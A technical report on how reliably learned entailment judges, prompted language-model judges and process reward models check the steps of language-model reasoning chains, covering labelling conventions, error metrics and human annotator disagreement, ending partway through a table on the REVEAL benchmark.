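# How reliable learned entailment judges are as automatic checkers of reasoning steps

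## Entailment, reasoning steps and the judges that check them

An entailment judge is a learned model that takes premises and a conclusion and returns a verdict, or a score, on whether the conclusion follows. Researchers first used this task to compare language-processing systems, and now also use it to check the reasoning that language models write. Given a hard question, a language model usually writes a reasoning chain, or chain of thought, which is a sequence of steps from the question to the answer. People cannot read all of these chains, so developers have a judge check the steps and use its verdicts to discard bad answers or as rewards in training. Whether this works depends on how often the judge is right. That is hard to measure because "follows" has a strict and a loose meaning, and because researchers label and count mistakes in different ways.

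### Strict and loose entailment

In logic and linguistics, premises entail a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if the premises are true. Logicians distinguish two kinds of entailment. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that formal entailment holds whatever the non-logical words mean, while semantic entailment depends on their meanings. "Tom is tall and thin" formally entails "Tom is thin", because the inference works with any pair of adjectives. "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight" only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean, so a program that uses only logical form will reject the inference unless someone adds a rule that thin people are not overweight.

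Research on language processing mostly uses a looser relation, textual entailment, which holds when a typical reader of the premises would infer that the conclusion is most likely true. Poliak (2020), in *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, quotes the guidelines for an early test set, which told annotators to accept inferences that were "very probable (but not completely certain)". Some linguists objected that this was no longer entailment, and Poliak would have preferred the word "inference".

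*Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a conclusion that is likely but not strictly entailed. The premises are that Sarah put on her running shoes, that she stretched by the sidewalk, and that the sun was setting. The conclusion is that Sarah is going for an evening run. Most readers would agree, and You and colleagues suggest 0.85 as a score that a judge might return. But the premises could all be true if Sarah were on her way to a gym, so they don't strictly entail the conclusion. A proof that relies on a step like this has a gap, though the difference is harmless in small talk.

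Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. SNLI, a collection of more than half a million such pairs, includes the premise "A woman is talking on the phone while standing next to a dog". Paired with this premise, "A woman is on the phone" is labelled entailment. "A woman is walking her dog" is labelled neutral because the premise leaves it open, and "A woman is sleeping" is labelled contradiction, on the assumption that both sentences describe the same woman. For checking reasoning, the distinction that matters is between entailment and the other two labels, because a neutral conclusion may be true without following from the premise.

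### Valid, grounded and sound steps

A reasoning step *i* consists of one or more premises p₁, …, pₙ and a conclusion cᵢ. Sadeddine and Suchanek (2025), in *Verifying the Steps of Deductive Reasoning Chains*, give definitions that apply to each step separately. A step is valid if cᵢ follows from p₁, …, pₙ, whether or not those premises are true. It is grounded if every premise comes from the given text C or from the conclusion of an earlier step. A step is sound if it is both valid and grounded, and a chain is sound if all its steps are.

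Their example concerns a video game. The text states that any game in the Top List was acclaimed by the critics or sold a million units, that "Legend of Zelda" is in the Top List, and that the critics did not acclaim it. Did it sell a million units? It did, since only that alternative remains. The chain gets there by another road:

1. "Legend of Zelda" is in the Top List, and any game in the list was acclaimed or sold a million. Therefore the critics acclaimed it.
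2. The critics acclaimed it, and any acclaimed game sold a million. Therefore it sold a million.

The answer is right, although neither step is sound. Step 1 is grounded, but its conclusion contradicts the text and does not follow from an "or" statement. Step 2 is valid but relies on a rule that no one supplied, that acclaimed games sell a million copies.

In textbook logic, an argument is sound when it is valid and its premises are true. Here groundedness replaces truth, because a judge that has only a text can check where a premise came from but can't independently check whether it is true. The premise in step 2 that the critics acclaimed the game therefore counts as grounded, even though it is false, because it is the conclusion of step 1.

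Language models often reach the right answer despite a wrong step. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had mathematicians look for the first error in solutions written by twelve open language models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, 3.5% contained a wrong step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets. A correct answer is therefore weaker evidence of correct reasoning on harder problems.

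Papers also score steps on other qualities, often under the same names. In their survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) separate validity and groundedness from coherence and utility. A step lacks coherence if it uses something the chain has not yet introduced, such as "Next, we add 42 to 16" where nothing explains the 42. Utility is a step's contribution to reaching the correct answer. Lee and Hockenmaier also note that work on mathematics tends to define validity as correctness, for example accurate calculation, while work on factual questions defines it as entailment. The two usually coincide, but "Let's call the numerator x" is a good step even though no earlier step entails it.

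### Three kinds of judge

An NLI classifier is an entailment judge fine-tuned on labelled text pairs. It is usually much smaller than a general language model and takes little compute to run. A single network processes the premise and conclusion together and returns one of the NLI labels, or a probability for each. The training pairs may look little like reasoning steps. For example, the premises in SNLI are photo captions.

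A prompted judge is a general language model instructed in ordinary words to decide whether a step follows. It may write out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Papers also call it a "critic model" or "LLM-as-a-judge". A hybrid, the generative verifier, first writes a rationale and then turns it into a number through a small extra layer.

A process reward model is a language model trained to score each step of a solution, and its scores depend on where its training labels come from. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark steps in solutions to competition problems as positive, negative or neutral, producing PRM800K, a set of 800,000 step labels. Positive meant "correct and reasonable", and neutral covered steps that were subtly misleading, or technically valid but a poor idea. The labels are therefore close to judgements of validity, but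 they also partly reflect people's opinions about which steps are worth taking.

Human labels are expensive, so many developers label steps automatically using Monte Carlo estimation. A second model, the completer, continues the solution *N* times from the step in question, and a program counts the number *k* of continuations that reach the known answer. The label is *k*/*N* or, in a cruder version, 1 if *k* is above zero and 0 otherwise.

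Such a label estimates the chance of eventual success, which is different from validity. A wrong step can get a good label if the completer recovers from the error or reaches the right answer by luck, and a correct step can get a bad label if the completer fails to finish a hard problem. The first step of the Zelda chain looks fine by this standard because the continuation reached the right answer. *SCAN* (2025) notes that a model trained on these labels estimates the completer's potential to reach the answer from that step, and that completers make mistakes.

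In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues on the Qwen team (2025) trained the same kind of model on three sorts of label. They tested each version on ProcessBench, where it had to find the first wrong step or pass the solution. The average score was 40.1 out of 100 with 860,000 Monte Carlo samples, 46.5 when a prompted judge labelled the same 860,000 solutions, and 56.5 with 264,000 human-labelled samples. When the task was to choose the best of eight answers, the order reversed, but the scores were within a point of each other (65.9, 65.3 and 64.9). Monte Carlo labels, which forecast whether a solution will succeed, can therefore be useful for picking answers but are a poor guide to whether a step follows.

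The errors went in both directions. On Omni-MATH, the version with the team's own Monte Carlo data passed only 54.4% of error-free solutions. A version with an older Monte Carlo dataset passed 95.0% of them but located the error in only 4.0% of the faulty ones.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) write in *Hard2Verify* that process reward models measure only whether a step could lead to a correct answer. That claim is too broad, because some of these models are trained on human labels of correctness. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that the literature uses the same name for both kinds of model, so a reader has to check which labels a model was trained on before interpreting its scores.

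### The checking procedure

A chain of reasoning must be split into steps before it can be checked. The usual rule splits the text at sentence ends or blank lines, but models format text differently, so the same rule produces fragments from one model's output and whole paragraphs from another's. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by training their solution-writing model to put each step on its own line. Zheng and colleagues removed all line breaks, had a language model insert new ones, and discarded solutions whose final answer had changed in the process. Step size limits what a checker can find, since a verdict on a whole paragraph does not show where in the paragraph an error is.

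The checker must also choose which premises to give the judge, because few chains state which earlier claims a step relies on. It can supply everything that came before, only the given text, or only the earlier claims that have already passed. You et al. compared these options on artificial chains of rules. In one chain, step 7 applies a nonexistent rule from AZ to SG, and step 8 then applies a real rule from SG to C6. With all previous claims as premises, step 8 scored 1.00 because the premises included the unsupported claim SG. With only the given text, step 8 scored 0.00, but so did step 5, a correct step that depended on intermediate results. Their proposed method, ARES, keeps each earlier claim as a premise with a probability equal to that claim's own entailment score, and averages over many such draws. It gave step 5 a score of 0.79 and step 8 a score of 0.00.

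One can ask a judge to check a single step, to label every step at once, or to give only the position of the first error. The choice can affect accuracy. When Pandit and colleagues switched Gemini 2.5 Pro from naming the first error to labelling every step, and read the first error off the labels, its balanced accuracy (defined below) at finding that error rose from 52.5% to 66.1%. On a stricter measure, some weaker judges did worse after the same change.

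If the judge returns a score, steps that score below a chosen threshold count as wrong. A higher threshold catches more bad steps but also rejects more good ones, and it has no natural value. You et al. tried every score that occurred in one part of their data as the threshold, kept the one that gave the best result there, and applied it to the rest. A threshold that works for one collection of problems may not work for another.

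The last stage combines the step verdicts into one verdict for the chain. Pandit and colleagues fail a solution if any step fails. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. Others use the average or the final step's score alone. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.20, the average is still high at 0.875, but the product is 0.13. Averaging is a poor choice because a single wrong step is enough to break a proof. However, products shrink as chains get longer, even when every step is good.

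### Counting a judge's mistakes

A judge can make two kinds of error, and papers name them inconsistently. Sadeddine and Suchanek treat the valid step as the "positive" class, so a false positive is a bad step that the judge passed. *BioPRM* (2026), which deals with laboratory protocols, treats the error as the positive class, so a false positive is a good step that the judge flagged. In this report, a false acceptance is a wrong step or proof that the judge passes, and a false rejection is a correct step or proof that the judge flags.

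Take a judge that has checked 100 steps, of which 90 are correct:

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct steps | 81 | 9 (false rejections) | 90 |
| Wrong steps | 6 (false acceptances) | 4 | 10 |

The judge gives the right verdict on 85 of 100 steps. A judge that accepted every step without reading it would be right on 90. This useless judge scores higher on plain accuracy because most steps are correct, so the few wrong ones hardly affect the total.

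The remedies first score each class separately. Precision for errors is the share of rejected steps that really are wrong, and recall for errors is the share of wrong steps that the judge rejects. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). The same three figures for correct steps count acceptances instead of rejections, and macro-F1 is the plain average of the two F1 scores. Balanced accuracy leaves out precision and averages *a*, the share of correct steps accepted (here 81/90 = 0.90), and *r*, the share of wrong steps rejected (here 4/10 = 0.40).

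| Measure | Calculation | This judge | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (81 + 4) / 100 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Precision, errors | 4 / (4 + 9) | 0.31 | undefined |
| Recall, errors | 4 / (4 + 6) | 0.40 | 0 |
| F1, errors | 2 × 4 / (2 × 4 + 9 + 6) | 0.35 | 0 |
| Precision, correct steps | 81 / (81 + 6) | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Recall, correct steps | 81 / (81 + 9) | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| F1, correct steps | 2 × 81 / (2 × 81 + 6 + 9) | 0.92 | 0.95 |
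| Macro-F1 | (0.35 + 0.92) / 2 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| Balanced accuracy | (a + r) / 2 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Harmonic mean of a and r | 2ar / (a + r) | 0.55 | 0 |

The harmonic mean in the last row penalizes a judge most when its two rates differ widely, since it falls to zero when either rate does. ProcessBench reports it as "F1", although it is not F1 in the ordinary sense, and Pandit and colleagues call it "Balanced F1" to prevent confusion. Each ProcessBench item is a whole solution, and the judge gets credit for a faulty one only if it names the step where the first error occurs, so blind guessing would score well under 50.

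Precision, however, depends on the share of steps that are wrong. If half the steps in a collection are wrong, the same judge, with the same *a* and *r*, has a precision for errors of 0.80 instead of 0.31, while its balanced accuracy stays at 0.65. That stability makes balanced accuracy useful for comparing judges across datasets, but precision is still the figure that matters to someone who must deal with the flagged steps one by one.

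Two of these measures together can reveal a weakness that neither shows alone. On the steps of Hard2Verify, where 1,080 of 1,860 are correct, GPT-4.1 had a balanced accuracy of 56.2% and a harmonic mean of 24.7%. Only one pair of rates fits both numbers, roughly 98% and 14%. Pandit and colleagues found that weak judges accept nearly everything, so the 98% must be the share of correct steps that it accepted and the 14% the share of wrong steps that it caught. Its plain accuracy works out at about 63%, which alone would have made it look only mediocre.

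None of these averages shows which mistake is worse. Sadeddine and Suchanek consider false acceptance more harmful because it lets an unsound step through, so they add a variant of F1 for valid steps that weights precision more than recall.

### Steps that follow from a mistake

All of this assumes that each step has a correct label, but there is no agreed label for a common case, a step that follows correctly from an earlier mistake. You et al. describe a chain about a fraction equal to 2/5, with numerator x and denominator 3x − 7. The chain miscopies 2/5 as 3/5, then multiplies out incorrectly to get 5x = 9x − 20, where the last number should be 21. It then concludes that x = 5, which follows from that equation even though the equation is wrong.

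Some researchers count such a step as valid. Sadeddine and Suchanek's definition does, and because they allow a step to be grounded in earlier conclusions, they also count it as sound, though not the chain as a whole. *BioPRM* likewise does not automatically treat the unchanged steps after an error as wrong.

Others count a step that follows from an earlier mistake as wrong. You et al. call it a propagated error and class it as unsound. Hard2Verify also marks such steps incorrect, following mathematics competitions, where only a fully correct solution earns full points. *AutoPRM* (2024) labels every step after the first significant error incorrect, without checking whether the step depends on that error.

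The third policy is to leave the step without a label. Zheng and colleagues argue that once a solution has x = 2 where it should have x = 3, the correctness of later steps becomes "ambiguous or debatable", so ProcessBench records only the earliest error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first incorrect step, partly to limit labelling costs and simplify their comparison of training methods. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) deletes all steps after the first incorrect one from its data.

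*AudioProcessBench* (2026), which covers reasoning about sound recordings, uses a mixed rule. After an error, a later step counts as correct if it only restates the position so far, but as wrong if it uses the error to rule out an option or reach an answer.

The choice of policy changes scores considerably. If a ten-step chain has an error in the third step and valid deductions from it afterwards, a judge that flags only the third step makes no mistakes under the first policy. Under the second, the same judge catches one of eight wrong steps and falsely accepts the other seven. Under the third, it is perfect again, but it is scored on only three steps. Only the first policy labels every step by whether it follows from its premises, while the second labels a step by whether the chain justifies asserting it. Balanced accuracies from two benchmarks may therefore measure different things.

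Even the position of the first error depends on a convention. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a judge on labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, and marks the first step that lacks justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects the validity of the solution. The LeanPRM judge should therefore flag an error earlier than the ProcessBench annotators did when a step is true but unjustified. Across three successive training checkpoints, the number of errors it flagged too early, according to the ProcessBench labels, rose from 158 to 236 to 379. The researchers suspect that the difference in convention accounts for most of their judge's shortfall on ProcessBench, but they have not tested this.

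## How far people agree on what follows from what

Most benchmarks for entailment judges store one label per item and count any other answer as wrong. This is fair only if people would usually give the stored label. People's score on the same test is called the human ceiling. A judge's agreement with annotators means little unless we know how often annotators agree with each other.

### Many judgements per pair

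Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, asked whether disagreement about inferences is just noise. They drew 100 sentence pairs from each of five datasets and had 50 paid online workers rate each pair on a slider from "definitely not true" to "definitely true". After they removed unreliable workers and unusable ratings, 496 pairs remained, with an average of 39 ratings each.

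If the disagreement were noise, the ratings for a pair would scatter around a single value. For each pair, Pavlick and Kwiatkowski fitted a single bell curve and a mixture of several to most of the ratings, then checked which better predicted the ten they had held back. Most pairs had one peak, but in 20% of pairs the mixture had a second peak with more than a fifth of the weight. Extra peaks generally improved the predictions, so they were not just a result of which raters happened to be chosen.

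In a separate experiment, raters disagreed more when they saw more context. The variance of their ratings rose from 0.34 with single words to 0.41 with sentences and 0.56 with a full paragraph. Fatigue may explain some of the increase, since paragraphs take more effort to read.

Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, collected 100 labels per pair. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, includes 3,113 pairs from SNLI and MNLI, a similar collection with premises from letters, fiction and telephone calls. They chose pairs on which only three of the five original annotators had backed the majority label. The new majority differed from the old one on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. The pairs whose majority changed make up only 3.8% and 5.1% of the full development sets, so most stored labels are probably fine.

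Five votes are too few to settle a close case. If 60% of all readers would choose neutral and 40% entailment, a majority of a five-reader panel will choose entailment 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for a panel of 100.

To estimate how accurate people can be, Nie and colleagues had a new panel give another 100 labels to each of 200 pairs per collection, then compared the panel's majority vote with both earlier sets of labels. The table also shows RoBERTa-large, the most accurate of the nine NLI classifiers they tested.

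| Agreement with | Fresh human panel | RoBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI, original label | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| SNLI, majority of 100 | 94% | 78.7% |
| MNLI, original label | 66% | 67.4% |
| MNLI, majority of 100 | 86% | 63.5% |

The classifier scores 15 points below people on SNLI and 22 below on MNLI when both are measured against the better labels. It appears to match people when the original labels are used, because poor labels lower the human score. The highest score one person could reach alone would be lower than the panel's, because a single reader will often side with the minority when people disagree about a pair.

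The classifiers' accuracy also fell as people agreed less, from about 90% on the pairs with the most agreement to about 50% on those with the least.

### An ambiguous pair

In one ChaosNLI pair, the premise is that at sunrise "a person is gliding with a huge parachute attached to them". The conclusion is "The person is falling to safety with the parachute". Of 100 annotators, 50 chose entailment and 50 chose neutral.

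Entailment and neutral are both defensible labels. A parachute is meant to bring people down unharmed, so someone gliding under one is falling to safety in the ordinary sense, which supports entailment. But "to safety" can also suggest an escape from danger, and the premise includes no danger. The person may be flying for fun, or may be about to land somewhere dangerous. On this reading, the label is neutral.

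The five original annotators split three to two for entailment, and SNLI stored "entailment". That label doesn't distinguish this pair from one on which everybody agrees. A judge that answers "neutral" loses a full point, although half of the larger panel agrees with it. If the population is evenly split, another five annotators would have been just as likely to produce "neutral".

### Separating mistakes from differences

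A split vote can also mean that some people misread the pair. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tried to separate mistakes from legitimate differences by having annotators reconsider their answers. Four annotators with a background in computational linguistics labelled 500 of the MNLI pairs in ChaosNLI. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. At least a month later, the same four judged whether each reason, including their own, made sense for its label, without seeing who had written it. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepted their own reason.

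The annotators had given 878 distinct labels to the 500 pairs. By this test, 129 of them (14.7%) were errors, which left 749. Every pair needs at least one label, so only the labels beyond the first show disagreement. There were 378 of these at the start and, assuming every pair kept at least one label, 249 after the errors were removed. So about a third of the apparent variation was error and two-thirds was legitimate difference.

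When Weber-Genzel and colleagues removed errors from the labels, agreement between annotators (Krippendorff's alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50. It rose to 0.69 when they kept only labels whose reasons the other annotators accepted. Some of this rise is automatic, since the procedure deletes labels that people reject.

VariErr's definition of error is also debatable. One premise gives the price of newspaper preprints as possibly "as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the conclusion is that they can cost as much as $5. An annotator first called this a contradiction and later withdrew the reason, so VariErr records an error, although two of the other three annotators still accepted the reason. The rule also records no errors for an annotator who never admits a mistake.

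Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, fitted statistical models to the VariErr data. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, errors varied more between pairs than between annotators (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 in their model). When they counted only labels that annotators later rejected themselves, the standard deviations were 0.05 for pairs and 1.19 for annotators. These estimates are rough because there were only four annotators, but the number of errors counted in this second way clearly depends on which annotator is reviewing their own labels.

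### Why people disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from personal habit. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, sorted the written reasons in VariErr and a smaller collection, LiveNLI, into eight types. One VariErr annotator chose neutral for nearly 60% of labels, and another did so for 44%. In LiveNLI, one annotator made inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, and another did so in 16%. *Human Label Variation as Stable Signal* (2026) also treats such differences in VariErr as a property of both the annotators and the sentences.

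People can also agree about the text and still choose different labels. In one pair from Hong and colleagues, an author starts with some hunches about agency management, and the conclusion is that the hunches were unrealistic. One annotator answered neutral because the text does not say whether they were realistic. Another answered contradiction, noting that the text does not call them unrealistic. This dispute is harmless for checking reasoning, since both labels mean that the conclusion does not follow. The parachute dispute does matter, because the step would pass under one of its two labels.

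Logical words may also cause disagreement. "Some dogs bark" entails "some animals bark", but "no dogs bark" entails "no puppies bark", not "no animals bark". A reader who loses track of the "no" will get the direction wrong. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to find conclusions in ChaosNLI with words of this kind, such as "few", "most" and "only". The 555 pairs with such conclusions drew more disagreement overall than the other 2,558. If one pair is drawn at random from each group, the pair with the logical word is 28 percentage points more likely to have the wider spread of answers than the narrower one. This modest difference is uncertain because the program made some mistakes, and Choi calculated that the effect could be negligible if they fell where they would distort the result most.

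For single pairs, logical structure explained very little of the disagreement. Grouping pairs into four types of logical word accounted for 3.3% to 3.6% of the variation in the spread of answers, and a model with 20 logical features accounted for 5%. Given one pair with above-median disagreement and one without, those features would identify the more disputed pair about 61% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. Choi also found no detectable difference in the kinds of disagreement, including the share of labels that VariErr counts as errors. ChaosNLI contains few easy pairs, which may weaken these relationships, but most of the disagreement must still come from other sources, such as vague wording and differing assumptions about the world. Both are less likely to affect formal-style reasoning steps, where agreement can reach 98.6%.

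Uncertainty is not the main reason people disagree, either. For *In the Eye of the Beholder*, Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026) collected five annotations for each of 225 pairs that SNLI had labelled neutral. On a six-point scale, average confidence was 5.4 when all five annotators agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two. The same annotators then judged each conclusion against the photograph the premise described. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs but rose for 85, so here too extra information did not reduce disagreement overall.

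### Whether models reproduce the spread

A judge could match every majority label without showing which pairs people disagree on. Researchers test for this by comparing a model's label probabilities with the shares of people who chose each label. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, Nie and colleagues found that none of the 2020 classifiers they tested came closer to the human shares than a baseline that gave every label a probability of one third.

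Newer models still predict the majority label much better than they predict how much people disagree. Riedler and colleagues tested 13 open models that accept both text and images. On the text pairs, the best two matched the majority label 91% of the time. But the models' uncertainty correlated only weakly with human disagreement, with a median rank correlation of 0.235 (1 would be a perfect match).

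Written reasoning helps models match the spread of human judgments a little. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) recorded the label probabilities of seven open reasoning models on ChaosNLI before and after the models reasoned, in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. For six of the seven, reasoning moved the probabilities closer to the shares of human annotators who chose each label, on both SNLI and MNLI. Accuracy did not always improve as well, and one Qwen model's accuracy on MNLI fell from 68.8% to 64.4% even though its probabilities moved closer to the human shares.

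Chen and colleagues then gave each model reasoning that another had written. On MNLI, the choice of reasoning text explained over 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human shares. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in distance. The text therefore largely determines which label is ranked first, while the probabilities of the other labels depend mostly on which model reads it. A likely reason is that reasoning usually ends with one answer and seldom includes an estimate of how many people would reject it.

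The kind of training may matter too. Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, studied hate speech, emotions and preferences between chatbot answers. On disputed items, models trained to reason by rewarding verifiably correct answers predicted how people split better than ordinary chat models did in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons. These tasks are more subjective than entailment, so the result may not apply to it. Riedler and Chen also tested fairly small models, with at most 70 billion parameters, and the strongest current models may do better.

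### When disagreement with the majority is an error

If a judge disagrees with a label on which people largely agree, it has probably made an error, provided that it and the annotators were answering the same question, but often they weren't. In another ChaosNLI pair, a man sees Adrin's hands cocking a pair of pistols, and the conclusion is that Adrin was preparing to fire them. Of 100 annotators, 94 chose entailment. That label is right for textual entailment, but a judge of strict entailment should answer neutral, because Adrin might be testing the pistols or making a threat.

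When people are split on a question of textual entailment, neither common answer is an error. A benchmark can drop such pairs, accept either label, or compare the judge's probabilities with the human shares. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski recommend the last option, as do Nie and colleagues. If the benchmark instead scores the judge against individual annotators, the judge's highest expected score on a pair is the most popular label's share of the votes, which it gets by giving that label. If the top label has 95% of the votes on half the pairs and 60% on the rest, the highest expected score overall is 77.5%, so a judge that scores 75% is close to the maximum.

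When people split on strict entailment, only one of the labels can be correct once the meanings of the words are fixed, because either some possible situation makes the premises true and the conclusion false, or none does. For the parachute pair, one such situation is a person gliding under a parachute towards a cliff, so the strict label is neutral no matter how many people choose entailment.

Extra crowd votes only measure more precisely what ordinary readers would infer, so they can't supply strict labels. Strict labelling requires people to search for counterexamples and to keep unstated background knowledge out of the premises, which takes training. Even the looser task needs some screening, since about 40% of the workers who applied to label NLI pairs for ChaosNLI failed a test of five easy examples.

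VariErr provides some indirect evidence for using trained annotators. Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked labels by how likely they were to be errors, then scored the rankings on a measure where a random ranking would get 14.7. Ranking by the votes of 100 crowd workers scored 32.5, while ranking by the judgements of the three other trained annotators scored 46.5. The comparison is biased towards the trained group, because they had read the reasons for each label and their own second thoughts determined which labels counted as errors. They weren't applying strict logic either, so the result does not show how accurate their labels would be if they did.

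## Judges compared with human labels on question-answering steps

The first automatic checkers of language models' written reasoning reused existing classifiers trained on sentence pairs like those in SNLI and MNLI. Between 2022 and 2024, several groups compared first these classifiers and then prompted judges with human labels on answers about general knowledge, sport and everyday life. Work from 2025 and 2026 covers logic exams, law and multi-hop questions, which require combining facts from several passages.

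### The first recipes: ROSCOE and ReCEval

Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, proposed 18 scores for a reasoning chain. Thirteen measure how similar two texts are, three measure fluency and grammar, and two use an NLI classifier. One of those two compares every pair of steps, and the other compares every step with every sentence of the source text. The classifier returns the probability that two sentences contradict each other, and the score depends only on the worst case:

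score = 1 − max p(contradiction)

A single contradiction is enough to give a chain a low score. But the formula treats entailed and neutral conclusions alike, so a step containing a made-up fact passes if the source never mentions the subject.

*RECEVAL* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023) added a test of entailment. A program splits each step into claims and sorts them into premises and a conclusion. In one example, the premises are that our moon is a moon and that the earth is a planet, and the conclusion is that both are planets. An NLI classifier then gives the probability that the premises entail the conclusion. A second score checks the conclusion for contradictions with the source and with earlier conclusions, much as ROSCOE does. A third, called informativeness, measures how much the step helps a language model predict the final answer.

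Prasad and colleagues noted that people often leave premises unstated, which can make a strict entailment test reject a reasonable step. As a looser alternative, they compared the probability a language model assigns to the conclusion with and without the stated premises. The score is the logarithm of the first probability divided by the second, so it is high when the premises make the conclusion much more probable under the model. This score is closer to textual entailment than to strict entailment.

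ReCEval gives a chain the score of its lowest-scoring step. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024), which describes a similar method with a prompted judge, uses the geometric mean of the step scores instead. In the earlier example of nine steps at 0.95 and one at 0.20, the minimum is 0.20 and the geometric mean is 0.81. The geometric mean makes sense if low scores are often the judge's mistake, but it hides a real error almost as much as a plain average does.

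Both groups tested their scores on correct chains into which a program had injected errors, and on chains written by language models in which expert annotators had marked errors. They reported Somers' D. If one chain with an error and one without are drawn at random, D is the chance that the faulty chain gets the worse score minus the chance that it gets the better one, so 1 is perfect separation and 0 is none. The table gives Prasad and colleagues' results for ROSCOE's contradiction scores and ReCEval's correctness scores. The chains come from EntailmentBank (deductions from stated facts), GSM8K (school mathematics) and DROP (questions about a paragraph).

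| Error | Chains | ROSCOE, contradiction | ReCEval, correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented claim, injected | EntailmentBank | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| Negation, injected | EntailmentBank | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Swapped content, injected | EntailmentBank | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Invented claim, marked by people | GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Logical error, marked by people | GSM8K | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Logical error, marked by people | DROP | 0.01 | 0.16 |

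Contradiction scores catch negations but miss most invented claims, as the formula would suggest. Prasad and colleagues confirmed this explanation by testing ReCEval's parts separately. On invented claims inserted for the test, the entailment score alone reached 0.71 and the contradiction score alone only 0.14. The entailment score rose to 0.89 when they used the correct division into claims instead of the program's, so some of the judge's apparent errors came from how the program split the claims.

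The results in the lower half of the table are weaker. A D of 0.25 means that, ties aside, the faulty chain gets the worse score in about 62% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Injected errors are easier to detect partly because each chain contains only one, made by a fixed rule, while a model-written chain can contain several. The subject matter also differs, so the table does not show how much of the drop comes from the errors themselves. The figures also overstate the performance of both methods, because Prasad and colleagues reported the best result among the variants of each.

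Neither method had a threshold that worked on every dataset. Golovneva and colleagues found that their scores separated altered from unaltered chains well within a single dataset, but that the whole range of scores shifted between datasets. For one similarity score, a threshold chosen on EntailmentBank would have flagged almost every chain in another dataset, including the correct ones.

### How people labelled REVEAL

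*A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) introduces REVEAL, a benchmark for measuring how often a judge is right about a single step, which a correlation over whole chains does not show. Its main part contains 1,002 answers to 704 questions, with 3,360 steps in total. The questions cover general knowledge, links between named people and places, the plausibility of sentences about sport, and estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week. The language models Flan-PaLM, GPT-3 and Flan-UL2 wrote the answers.

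The annotators first decided whether a step states a fact, draws an inference or does both. For a factual step, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs and marked whether each fully supported the step, partly supported it, contradicted it or did none of these. For a logical step, they decided whether it followed from the steps before it, assuming all the stated facts were true.

In one example, the first step wrongly gives Texas a population of 39.53 million, the second gives California 39.24 million, and the third concludes that Texas has more people. The annotators should mark the third step as logically correct because it follows from the two figures, so REVEAL's logical label is a judgement of validity. Its support label resembles groundedness, but the source is Wikipedia instead of a given text. Logical steps after a logical error have no label.

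Jacovi and colleagues separated checking facts from checking logic because they found that the two tasks interfere with each other. They ran three pilot rounds to select and train annotators, and asked for a written reason with every label. Five people from a pool of 13 labelled each item, except for about 5% of labels, which the researchers supplied themselves with three people per item. Even so, agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was only 0.49 for factual steps and 0.46 for logical ones. The VariErr annotators reached about the same level on sentence pairs after discarding their own mistakes.

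Jacovi and colleagues set a whole answer aside as undecided if fewer than three of the five annotators agreed on a label for even one of its steps. This removed 224 of 1,226 answers, or 18%. They tested judges only on the remaining 1,002, so the scores below apply to steps on which most annotators agreed.

The researchers then looked for the causes of disagreement in the answers they had set aside. A step could have more than one cause.

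| Cause of disagreement | Factual steps | Logical steps |
|---|---|---|
| How much general knowledge to assume | 26% | 15% |
| Where one label ends and the next begins | 24% | – |
| Specialist knowledge | 13% | 8% |
| An estimate stated too firmly | 13% | – |
| Unclear reference | 13% | 31% |
| Calculation or unit that is hard to check | – | 42% |
| An invalid inference earlier in the chain | 1% | 29% |
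| Whether the step is relevant | – | 23% |

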